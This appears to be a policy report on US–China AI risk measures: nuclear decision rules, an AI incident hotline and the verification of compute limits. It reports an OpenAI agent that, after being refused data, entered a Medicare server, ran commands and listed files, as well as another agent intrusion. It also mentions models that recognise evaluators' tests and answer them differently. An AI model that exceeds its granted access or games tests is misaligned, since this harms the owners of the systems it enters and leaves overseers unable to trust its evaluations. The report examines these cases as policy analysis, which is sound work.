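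They could then deal with warning and assessment. Both will want AI to help with the growing volume of sensor data, so neither is likely to ban it from this work. They could instead promise that officers will not report an alarm to the leader as a confirmed attack until they have checked it against a second source that does not depend on the same software. Petrov had such a source in the ground radars. A similar rule for advice would require staff to tell the leader which parts of an assessment came from a machine.

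A promise by the United States and China not to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems would protect the people who operate them. A hacker who corrupted China's warning data could cause the kind of false alarm that Americans most need China to recognise as false. Military planners would resist such a promise because disabling an enemy's communications is an attractive way to begin a war, and neither side could easily confirm that the other had given up the idea.

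Each government could make this more credible by publishing its rules and having its officers explain them to their counterparts once a year. The two militaries could also discuss past false alarms, which are less sensitive than current equipment. These steps would fall well short of verification, but they would make it harder for officers to quietly abandon a procedure they have to describe to a rival every year.

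The United States would give up little by accepting human involvement in "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, because Trump's administration restated that policy in May 2026. China would be committing to more than it has so far, since it declined to endorse the same words in Seoul, and would probably want something in return. In July 2024, China proposed that the nuclear powers promise one another never to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States has always refused to do. American negotiators may therefore do better to begin by defining a decision, which would build on a sentence that Xi has already accepted.

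## Warning each other about AI incidents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Soviet diplomats in Washington gave their telegrams to a messenger, and the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled hoping the man would not stop on the way to talk to a girl (quoted in Ruhl). The two governments set up a direct line the next year, and by 1987 they had added three more arrangements to keep an accident or misunderstanding from starting a war.

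### The Cold War channels

| Year | Arrangement | Who used it | What they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | Heads of government | Written messages in a crisis |
| 1971 | Nuclear accidents agreement | Governments, mainly over the hotline | Warnings of accidents, unidentified objects and some missile launches |
| 1972 | Incidents at sea agreement | Navies | Signals between ships, notices of dangerous exercises, complaints |
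| 1987 | Nuclear risk reduction centres | Duty officers | Routine notices in fixed formats |

The hotline connected teleprinters rather than telephones. Writing gave leaders time to think and made translation errors less likely. Washington and Moscow first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, American aircraft took off from a carrier in the Mediterranean. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline where the aircraft were going and why, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI incident channel would have much the same purpose, letting one government explain an event that the other might mistake for an attack.

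The 1971 US–Soviet agreement required each side to notify the other immediately if an accident might detonate a nuclear weapon or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects. This duty applied only when the event could lead to nuclear war, and each government judged that for itself. In November 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a Soviet attack. Moscow apparently learned of this from the press, and Brezhnev sent a complaint. Nobody is known to have told Washington about the false alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983.

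The 1972 agreement dealt with American and Soviet ships and aircraft that harassed each other at sea. It barred crews from simulating attacks on the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met nearly every year to review complaints, and the meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The American navy reported far fewer dangerous encounters after the agreement.

The risk reduction centres opened in 1988, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff worked around the clock, exchanging notices of missile launches and of inspections under the INF Treaty. The work was dull, but it meant each government could always reach someone on the other side who knew the procedure. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against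 interfering in the American election.

The effect of the hotline itself is hard to judge because, as Ruhl points out, most crisis messages are still secret and nobody can test what would have happened without it. The evidence for the naval agreement is better, because the navies could count their encounters before and after it.

### The US–China record

The United States and China have had a direct telephone line between their capitals since 1998 and a military one, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats telephoned Chinese officials for hours without getting an answer. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and the US defence secretary, Lloyd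 Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a call.

The military line has worked at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese armed forces feared a surprise American attack before the presidential election. According to Ruhl, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the line to promise his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack.

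Analysts usually explain China's reluctance to use hotlines by its view of American behaviour. The United States flies and sails close to China's coast, and some Chinese specialists compare a hotline to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. If the United States is unsure how a crisis would end, it may stay further away. Refusing a call is also a low-risk way to show displeasure. The Chinese system is slow as well, because a general who answers may have no authority to say anything until the Party leadership has agreed on a position.

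If an American company's model broke into a Chinese computer by mistake, Beijing would want to know, and listening to the explanation would not imply that it accepted American patrols. But Chinese officials would still need permission to reply, and Beijing might withhold a reply to protest about something else. In 2022, China cancelled several military meetings with the United States over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, including talks on safety at sea.

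### The channel agreed in September 2026

On 20 September, Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for national security events and told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to Sedensky. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty, and that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

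Trump and Xi agreed to the channel that week. But on 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Bessent may have given the interview before the agreement, but more likely the leaders had approved the idea of a channel and left the procedure for later.

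Bessent described the channel again in his speech of 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that by then he expected the two sides to set up a direct line so that either could promptly alert the other to "serious incidents involving its models". A week later, according to EconoTimes, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line, which incidents qualified or what the receiver of an alert should do. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

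In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. She does not consider it arms control, because it doesn't restrain either country's AI and includes no means of enforcement or verification. That may also be why the two governments agreed to it so quickly.

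### Who should answer

Leaders speaking over a direct line can commit their governments, but they rarely understand how a model got into a server. The technical staff who can read the logs have no authority to promise that their government will hold back. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and notes that much of the expertise is in companies and universities. She suggests starting modestly, with emergency contact points in each country's relevant agencies.

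In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a larger structure, in which a coordinating group would oversee military and civilian subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. They would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, write notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when they are regular and narrow and both sides see some value in them.

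The best arrangement for AI would resemble the risk reduction centres, with technical duty officers who can reach a senior official at any hour. Xiao's contact points would be enough to begin with, as long as each government published contact details for an office and not just a named person, because people change jobs.

Military accidents need a separate route. Ruhl imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US armed forces would want to tell the Chinese within minutes that nobody had ordered the drone's movements. The existing military link would be the natural choice if officers could reach each other on it without arranging the call first. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already suggested an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 naval agreement, which Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed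 forces, has praised as a model for the US and China.

### What to report

A voluntary channel is easy to accept, but a government can stay silent whenever an incident embarrasses it. A duty to report is stronger in principle, though the 1971 US–Soviet agreement contained one and both sides seem to have found reasons not to apply it. Washington also cannot report an accident that a private American company has kept to itself, so each government would first have to require its own companies to report incidents to it.

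The threshold for a warning is harder to set. If it is too low, serious warnings will get lost among trivial reports, and if it is too high, officers will use the line so rarely that they forget how. "National security event" is a poor test because each government would decide what threatens the other's security. A short list of events would be clearer. It could include a model from one country entering the other's government or infrastructure computers without permission, a model running outside its developer's control, and an AI-guided weapon malfunctioning near the other's forces.

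One incident from the spring of 2026 would not fit that list, because no model had escaped or hacked anything. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN report cited in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). Washington would be very reluctant to tell Beijing about such a mistake, because that would reveal how it watches Chinese shipping. The better safeguard here would have been for an American officer to ask a Chinese one about the cargo before anyone boarded the ship, although the answer might not have been true.

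Bessent's phrase "its models" does not clearly cover incidents that begin in third countries. A criminal in a third country could download a Chinese open-weight model and attack an American bank with it, and Beijing might know nothing about it. Ruhl describes a company in a third country whose model begins to accumulate money and probe infrastructure. Neither Washington nor Beijing would own that model, but whichever noticed first would want to tell the other. The 1971 agreement dealt with a similar problem by requiring each country to report unidentified objects as well as its own accidents.

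### Secrets and forged messages

A useful notice can be short. The receiver needs to know which computers the model entered, when, from which network addresses, what it did there and whether it has stopped. The receiver does not need the model's weights, training details or the prompts that started it. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation could begin with sharing small amounts of non-sensitive technical information.

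The most awkward secret to share is the software flaw the model used to break in. A government that learns of the flaw could exploit it on other computers running the same software. The sender should therefore tell the software's maker at the same time, so that a repair is already under way. Withholding details of the flaw would leave the victim exposed and make the notice look like an excuse.

Forgery matters more than it did in 1963 because AI can imitate an official's voice or writing. The hotline encrypted each message with a random tape held only at its two ends, and operators tested the line every hour. For an AI channel, each government could hand over a cryptographic public key in person. The sending office would sign every notice with the matching private key, which it never shares, and the receiver would use the public key to check who sent the notice and whether anyone had altered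 it. Each notice would also carry a time and a serial number, so that a hacker could not pass off an old one as new. For serious alerts, the receiver could call back on a separate line. These checks would confirm who sent a notice, but not whether its contents were true.

### If the Medicare server had been Chinese

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a computer service that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent tried to obtain non-public data from one health agency. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare service between 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June.

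OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, uses for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily check and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman had not mentioned the intrusion.

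As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack. If the service had instead belonged to a Chinese health agency, and a working channel had existed, the notices might have gone as follows.

| When | Who tells whom | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI to the American contact point | Computers entered, time, network addresses, commands the agent ran, whether it has stopped |
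| 13 August | American contact point to the Chinese one | The same facts, the flaw, and a statement that no US agency ordered the access |
| Within six hours | Chinese contact point to the American one | Receipt and urgent questions |
| 14 August | Chinese contact point to the health agency | The flaw to repair and the log entries to check |
| By 27 August | Technical staff of both countries to each other | What the agent read, any disagreement, whether the repair worked |

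The first notice to Beijing would say that the agent had run instructions on the server without a password, read parts of its program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. It would add that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. OpenAI gave Australia these facts in September. Beijing would have had them four weeks earlier, from an identifiable government office rather than in an email that anyone could have sent.

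The channel would not have helped during the 54 days between the intrusion on 19 June and 12 August, because OpenAI apparently did not know what had happened. Chinese security staff might have known. They would have seen a program from an American network fail at one health agency, move to another, look through its files and test whether it could write to the server. A spy preparing for a later attack would do much the same. OpenAI also works for the Pentagon, so Chinese officials would find it hard to believe that the company had acted alone.

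As an illustration, suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that an American intrusion was an accident. They expect the Americans to report 90 per cent of accidents within three days, and to falsely report 5 per cent of deliberate intrusions as accidents. A notice within three days would raise their estimate to about 82 per cent, while no notice would lower it to below 3 per cent.

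A channel that the Chinese trust therefore makes silence look more suspicious. If OpenAI has not noticed the intrusion, the Chinese will wrongly be almost certain that it was deliberate. If they had expected Americans to report only 10 per cent of accidents so quickly, silence would have left their estimate almost unchanged, at 19 per cent. The two governments should promise to notify each other within a set time after a company discovers an incident, and say openly that discovery may take months.

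The victim also needs a way to ask about an incident. On 19 June the Chinese contact point could have sent the network addresses to Washington and asked whether an American model was responsible. Washington would have passed the question to OpenAI, which owned the addresses and could have searched one morning's records instead of billions of runs. If OpenAI had found nothing, or Washington had not replied, Beijing could still have decided for itself who was responsible.

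An intrusion into health statistics would be very unlikely to start a war by itself. Beijing might accuse Washington publicly, retaliate against an American agency or suspend the AI dialogue. The danger would be much greater during a crisis over Taiwan, especially if the model had entered a power grid or a military supply system. Chinese commanders might then mistake the intrusion for the first stage of an American attack, and two months of silence would look like concealment.

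### Whether either side would answer or tell the truth

The usual objection to any channel with Beijing is that China has ignored crisis lines before. Ruhl accepts this but replies that it makes building a shared habit of using them more important. The argument is incomplete, because a habit needs two willing parties. But both of the famous failures involved requests to talk to officials after a confrontation that China blamed on the United States. A written notice about a software accident requires much less of the recipient. It also informs the other side even if nobody replies, while an unanswered call conveys almost nothing.

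Routine use would show fairly soon whether the channel worked. The two contact points could exchange a test message every day and a report on a minor incident every month, with a receipt due within six hours. If receipts stopped, Washington would learn of the problem before it had anything urgent to send. Xiao's examples suggest that both countries have a reason to keep up the practice, because one country's AI can help with an incident in the other. She writes that after an OpenAI agent broke into systems belonging to the American company Hugging Face in July, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

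The risk of deception is a more serious objection. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter protested over the hotline, and Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, although Soviet forces had just killed its president. An intelligence agency could similarly describe a deliberate intrusion as an AI accident. In the invented example, if the Americans sent false notices after half of their deliberate intrusions, a notice would raise the chance that an intrusion was accidental to only 31 per cent.

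The best protection against a spy agency passing off its hacking as an AI malfunction is to require each notice to include details the agency would want to keep secret. A notice that identifies the flaw exploited, the addresses used and the files involved lets the victim check its own logs, repair the server and look for the same addresses elsewhere. A spy agency that sent one would lose its way in and might expose other operations. It could still send one after being caught, when it had little left to lose, so a notice sent before the victim complains deserves much more trust than one sent afterwards. A bare statement that a model malfunctioned deserves very little trust whenever it is sent.

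## Checking that limits are kept

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on SALT I in 1972, neither would let the other's inspectors visit its missile bases. Each government watched the other with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which diplomats called "national technical means". Both sides promised not to interfere with them or to hide missile forces from them. This way of checking largely determined what the two countries could limit.

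### Launchers, warheads and earthquakes

Missile silos take months to build and never move, so satellites can photograph them, but satellites cannot show how many spare missiles are in a warehouse or how many warheads are under a nose cone. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. Although an empty silo is harmless, the number of silos gave each side a fair estimate of how many missiles the other could fire at once, the number that mattered for deterrence.

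The estimate soon got worse because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. SALT I did not limit warheads, so both countries added thousands of them without exceeding the ceiling on launchers. Negotiators tried to correct this in SALT II in 1979 with a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards a lower ceiling, whatever it held. Radars could follow the flight tests, so this rule also depended on something each side could observe.

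The negotiators of the 1963 test ban faced the same constraint. Seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed inspectors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and Moscow also had to consider that inspectors might be spies. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty left out underground tests.

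### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 INF Treaty went much further. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, many of which travelled on trucks and could be hidden in a shed. Inspectors from each country counted the other's missiles, watched soldiers destroy them, and could return to the bases at short notice for 13 years. By 1991 the two governments had destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside a plant in Utah. The Soviet factory still made a long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans X-rayed some of the canisters that left it.

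A complete ban made the inspectors' work simpler. If a treaty bans all missiles, finding one in a forest proves a violation, but if it allows 500, the inspector also has to know whether the permitted 500 are where they should be. Likewise, a halt to all large AI training runs would be easier to check than a limit on their size.

### What an AI limit could apply to

Trump and Xi's September agreement set no limits, so the two governments have nothing to check yet. A later agreement could apply to any of the following.

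| Subject | Example of a rule | What an outsider can see | What needs the other side's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A ceiling on the number each country owns | Some sales and production | Factory and ownership records |
| Data centres | No undeclared site above 10 megawatts | Large buildings and their cooling equipment | The machines inside |
| Training runs | Notice of any run above an agreed size | The data centre, but not its work | Logs or measurements from the chips |
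| Tested capabilities | No release of models above a certain hacking score | Open-weight models | Closed and unreleased models |
| Particular uses | Human approval of certain military actions | Very little | Weapons and command systems |

A rule on capabilities would address the danger most directly. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, explains why testing a company's public products is a poor check. The tests would miss models that the company or its government uses privately, and a dishonest company might recognise the tester's questions and have the model answer them differently. An inspector would also need to know that the tested model was the one in use.

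Rules on particular uses of AI, such as Trump and Xi's reported understanding on military decisions, are the hardest to verify. Neither government will let the other inspect its launch procedures, and both would be nearly as unwilling to allow inspection of AI in conventional weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, concludes that detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

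Chips and data centres are the nearest equivalent to missile launchers, because a country cannot train a large model without them. How useful they are as a measure depends on how many a dangerous training run needs.

### The chips and power behind a training run

An H100, an Nvidia chip that became common in AI data centres in 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used in training (Nvidia's specification gives 989 trillion). Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume they average 40 per cent of that maximum in a large run. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip therefore completes 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million operations, or about 3.1 × 10²¹.

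A run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 320,000 such chips for the whole 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ would need about 3,200. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. The larger run would then draw 320 megawatts, as much as a quarter of a million American homes, and the smaller one 3.2 megawatts. These figures are slightly low, because Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, which would bring the two runs to about 410 and 4 megawatts.

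Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A building with 10,000 H100s covers only about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

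An outsider would therefore almost certainly find a single site big enough for the 10²⁷ run, but would probably miss one just big enough for the 10²⁵ run. The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin because it comes from one researcher's software for finding data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, including one with a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, exactly what the 10²⁵ run requires. Intelligence agencies may do better.

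Newer chips, longer runs and more efficient training all reduce the number of chips needed. The newer chip in the next table is from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the rest of the rack.

| Conditions | Chips and power for a 10²⁷ run | Chips and power for a 10²⁵ run |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 320,000; 320 MW | 3,200; 3.2 MW |
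| Blackwell, 90 days | 130,000; 230 MW | 1,300; 2.3 MW |
| H100, one year | 79,000; 79 MW | 790; 0.8 MW |
| H100, 90 days, a tenth of the operations needed | 32,000; 32 MW | 320; 0.3 MW |
| Blackwell, one year, a tenth of the operations needed | 3,200; 6 MW | 32; 0.06 MW |

Any one of these changes alone leaves the larger run well above 10 megawatts. All three together bring it down to about 6 megawatts, which a satellite would probably miss. Developers can also train in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed of both chips, so a treaty would have to specify how to count 8-bit operations.

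More efficient training, unlike the other two changes, lets a country build a dangerous model without breaking the limit. A country that uses newer chips or trains for longer still breaks a limit of 10²⁷ operations if it exceeds it, but better methods could produce the same model with 10²⁶. The ceiling on launchers had the same problem when missiles began to carry several warheads. If the operations needed for a given ability fall by two-thirds a year, the model that took 320,000 H100s would need about 12,000 after three years and 4,000 after four. A fixed limit would therefore be useless within a few years, and a lower one would apply to sites that are much harder to find.

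Some proposals set limits that satellites could not police. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would have the United States and China lead a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations. By the arithmetic above, a training run at that limit takes about 320 H100s. The agreement would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, so it depends on finding the chips before anyone hides them.

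### Hidden data centres

A government that wanted to cheat could spread 320,000 chips over 64 sites of 5,000, each drawing 5 megawatts, or put a data centre inside a factory that already used a lot of power. Splitting a training run across sites slows it down, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count advances in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. Electricity records would only partly help inspectors find these sites, because other facilities also draw a lot of power around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts, and smelters and chemical plants also run day and night.

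Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no one can confidently rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. As the limit falls, finding hidden chips becomes impossible before the other two tasks do.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think more tracing would reduce the number unaccounted for to roughly a million. One government would need to control about a third of those to carry out a secret run of 10²⁷ operations. This is possible, but much less likely than a secret run of 10²⁵ operations, which would need only 3,200 missing chips.

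### Finding out what the chips are doing

Most of the world's large data centres are known, but a photograph of one does not show whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Baker and his colleagues break verification down into four claims: the models a country declares came from the training it described, those models pass any tests the agreement requires, the known data centres did no unrecorded work, and there are no hidden data centres. A country that cheats will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake, so money spent perfecting three checks is partly wasted if the fourth is weak.

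Researchers began to work seriously on these problems in 2023. That year, Mauricio Baker, the lead author of the RAND paper, published a study of nuclear verification. He concluded that governments could make the difficulties about as manageable for AI as they had been for nuclear weapons, provided they prepared early. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 are more specific about equipment. The table mostly follows Baker and colleagues' assessment, but the registry is based on Koopmanschap and Barten.

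| Method | What it would detect | What it would reveal | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from declared sites | Who has how much compute, and where | Feasible for new chips; many older ones are untraced |
| On-chip security features | Forbidden work, from the chip's own logs | Potentially everything the chip does | Basic versions exist; a state could get round them |
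| Network taps | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Data passing between chips, unless protected | Small pilots |
| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Compute missing from the declared total | When and how hard a site is working | Technical problems unsolved |
| Inspectors | Undeclared chips; machines running that should be off | The layout and security of a site | Available once governments allow them in |
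| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and false records | Whatever the person knows | Available, but of uncertain effect |
| National intelligence | Any of these | Sources and methods, if a government publishes its evidence | In use, but of uncertain effect |

A registry would track each chip from the factory to the data centre. This is practicable because few companies make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking technically sufficient for new chips, but they did not study how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. As China's chip industry grows, American officials would eventually want inspectors in Chinese factories. Dodge and Hochberg report estimates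 that the West's hold on the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years, and a registry would be easiest to start while that hold lasts.

Registries can also serve as lists of targets. A complete Chinese map of American data centres would help anyone planning the sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

On-chip features could give the most precise evidence, because the chip itself would record its work. But inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer. Chinese inspectors would need to believe that an American chip's records were accurate and that it sent no information to Washington. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China, and the company denied that there were any. American inspectors would have the same worry about chips from Huawei.

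Network taps avoid some of this, because both governments could examine the device before it is attached to the cables between the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how such a system would protect secrets. The tap records short digital fingerprints of the data passing through it, while the company keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random. The company must load the matching data into a secure computer, which repeats the calculation and reports only an answer in a form agreed beforehand. If the company substitutes innocent data, the fingerprint will not match.

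Random checks can be quite effective. If one record in a hundred conceals forbidden work, an inspector who opens 300 records at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. Smaller violations are harder to catch, and the chance falls to 3 per cent if only one record in 10,000 conceals such work.

### Running models or training them

It is easier to confirm that a data centre is only running finished models, known as inference, than to check the details of a training run. During training, thousands of chips must exchange large amounts of data, whereas a few chips can usually run a model by themselves. Scher and colleagues' draft would let a technical body restrict the connections between chips to prevent large-scale training while still allowing inference.

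Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying entirely on this approach. It suits a worldwide pause in training, which neither Washington nor Beijing wants. An agreement that let training continue up to a certain size would need a way to check the size of training runs, which is harder. Until that exists, the only dependable remedy for inspectors who could not tell what a site was doing would be to cut its power, which Koopmanschap and Barten mention as a last resort. A government is unlikely to sign an agreement under which inspectors might shut down its largest companies' data centres whenever they were in doubt.

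Simple accounts of how companies use their compute might be a better place to begin. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much goes to developing AI, to safety research and to serving customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. The US government could require this of American companies without waiting for China. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think the basic version would be too easy to cheat if companies were under orders to slow down. They expect stricter auditing to keep the error to about 6 per cent.

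Whether 6 per cent is good enough depends on the limit. If the figure refers to compute, auditors in a country with a million H100s could miss the work of 60,000 of them. In 90 days those chips could perform nearly 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is about a fifth of a 10²⁷ limit but almost 20 times a 10²⁵ limit.

### From designs to working equipment

Engineers had begun testing some of this equipment by late 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that its publisher, Amodo, a hardware firm that sells engineering services to this field, is building a system of network taps and repeated calculations for a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. These trials are useful, but a rack holds a few dozen chips at most, and the larger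 run in the calculation above needs hundreds of thousands.

Interest has grown among the people who build the models. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing AI down if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The request suggests that the tools were not yet available.

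The Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong co-wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* with Shih, Song and others (2026). They divide the options into oversight by people, technical proof and checks on infrastructure, and say that the methods vary in maturity. They also want research on verification that both countries can trust. Trust matters because even an American tap that worked well would be useless if Chinese engineers suspected that it was copying their models. The two countries could have two identical trial racks built, let each side's engineers attack the other's, and use only old models that neither minds losing.

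Better equipment may not make agreement easier. Daley argues that verification problems in AI make one another worse. Software that extracts more information from a data centre's power readings helps an inspector detect cheating, but it also lets a spy infer more about the owner's research. The owner then offers less data, the inspector becomes less certain, and opponents at home use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Taps that report only a yes or no would weaken this cycle, but only if both governments believe the taps do nothing else.

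### The case that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg think verification against an adversary is almost impossible, and completely impossible for AI. In their view, chip-hours, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. They expect that China would ignore the rules while American courts enforced them, and they fear that it would use its access to learn about American systems. They cite the political scientist Colin Gray, who argued that arms control between such rivals must fail, and they describe the Soviet record of compliance as extremely poor.

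The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence for their view, although they do not discuss it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992. A biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine plant, just as a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like any other.

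But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so the case shows what happens when rivals do not check. The same Soviet government also broke the ABM Treaty, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders where the treaty allowed such radars. American satellites found it during construction in 1983. Moscow denied any violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar, which never came into service. Soviet leaders were willing to cheat in both cases, but they gained much less from the radar because the Americans could see it.

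Chip-hours can be counted, as in the calculation above, and large numbers of chips are fairly conspicuous, so Dodge and Hochberg also go too far in saying that nobody can count anything in AI. Their objection is much stronger for small training runs, for model weights that fit on a few disks, and for the people who know how to train a model. The inequality they describe is real for methods that rely on whistleblowers, who would run a far greater risk in China, but applies less to network taps and registries, which would work the same way in both countries.

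### Catching violations in time

In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told senators that verification of the INF Treaty was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny Moscow the benefit. American officials did not claim that they could catch every violation of a nuclear treaty. Hiding 20 medium-range missiles would have gained the Soviet Union little, since its thousands of long-range warheads could hit the same targets.

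With AI, however, a single secret model could matter a great deal if it gave its owner a lasting lead, and the owner could copy the finished weights before anyone intervened. That leaves much less time to catch a violation. If intelligence and inspections together have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret training run in any given month, the chance of discovering a 90-day run before it ends is 88 per cent. But if the other government needs a month to confirm the evidence and act, only discoveries in the first two months help, and the chance falls to 75 per cent. A cheat with three times as many chips could finish in 30 days, before the other government could respond, but would have to hide nearly a million chips.

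The United States and China could gain time by setting the limit well below the level they fear. If both thought a run of 10²⁷ operations dangerous, they could require notice of any run above 10²⁶. A run of that size takes about 32,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, so a satellite could still find the site, and a violator would have to exceed the limit tenfold to reach the dangerous level. The margin would shrink as training became more efficient, so they would have to revise the limit every year. SALT I fixed its ceilings for five years, which would be far too long here.

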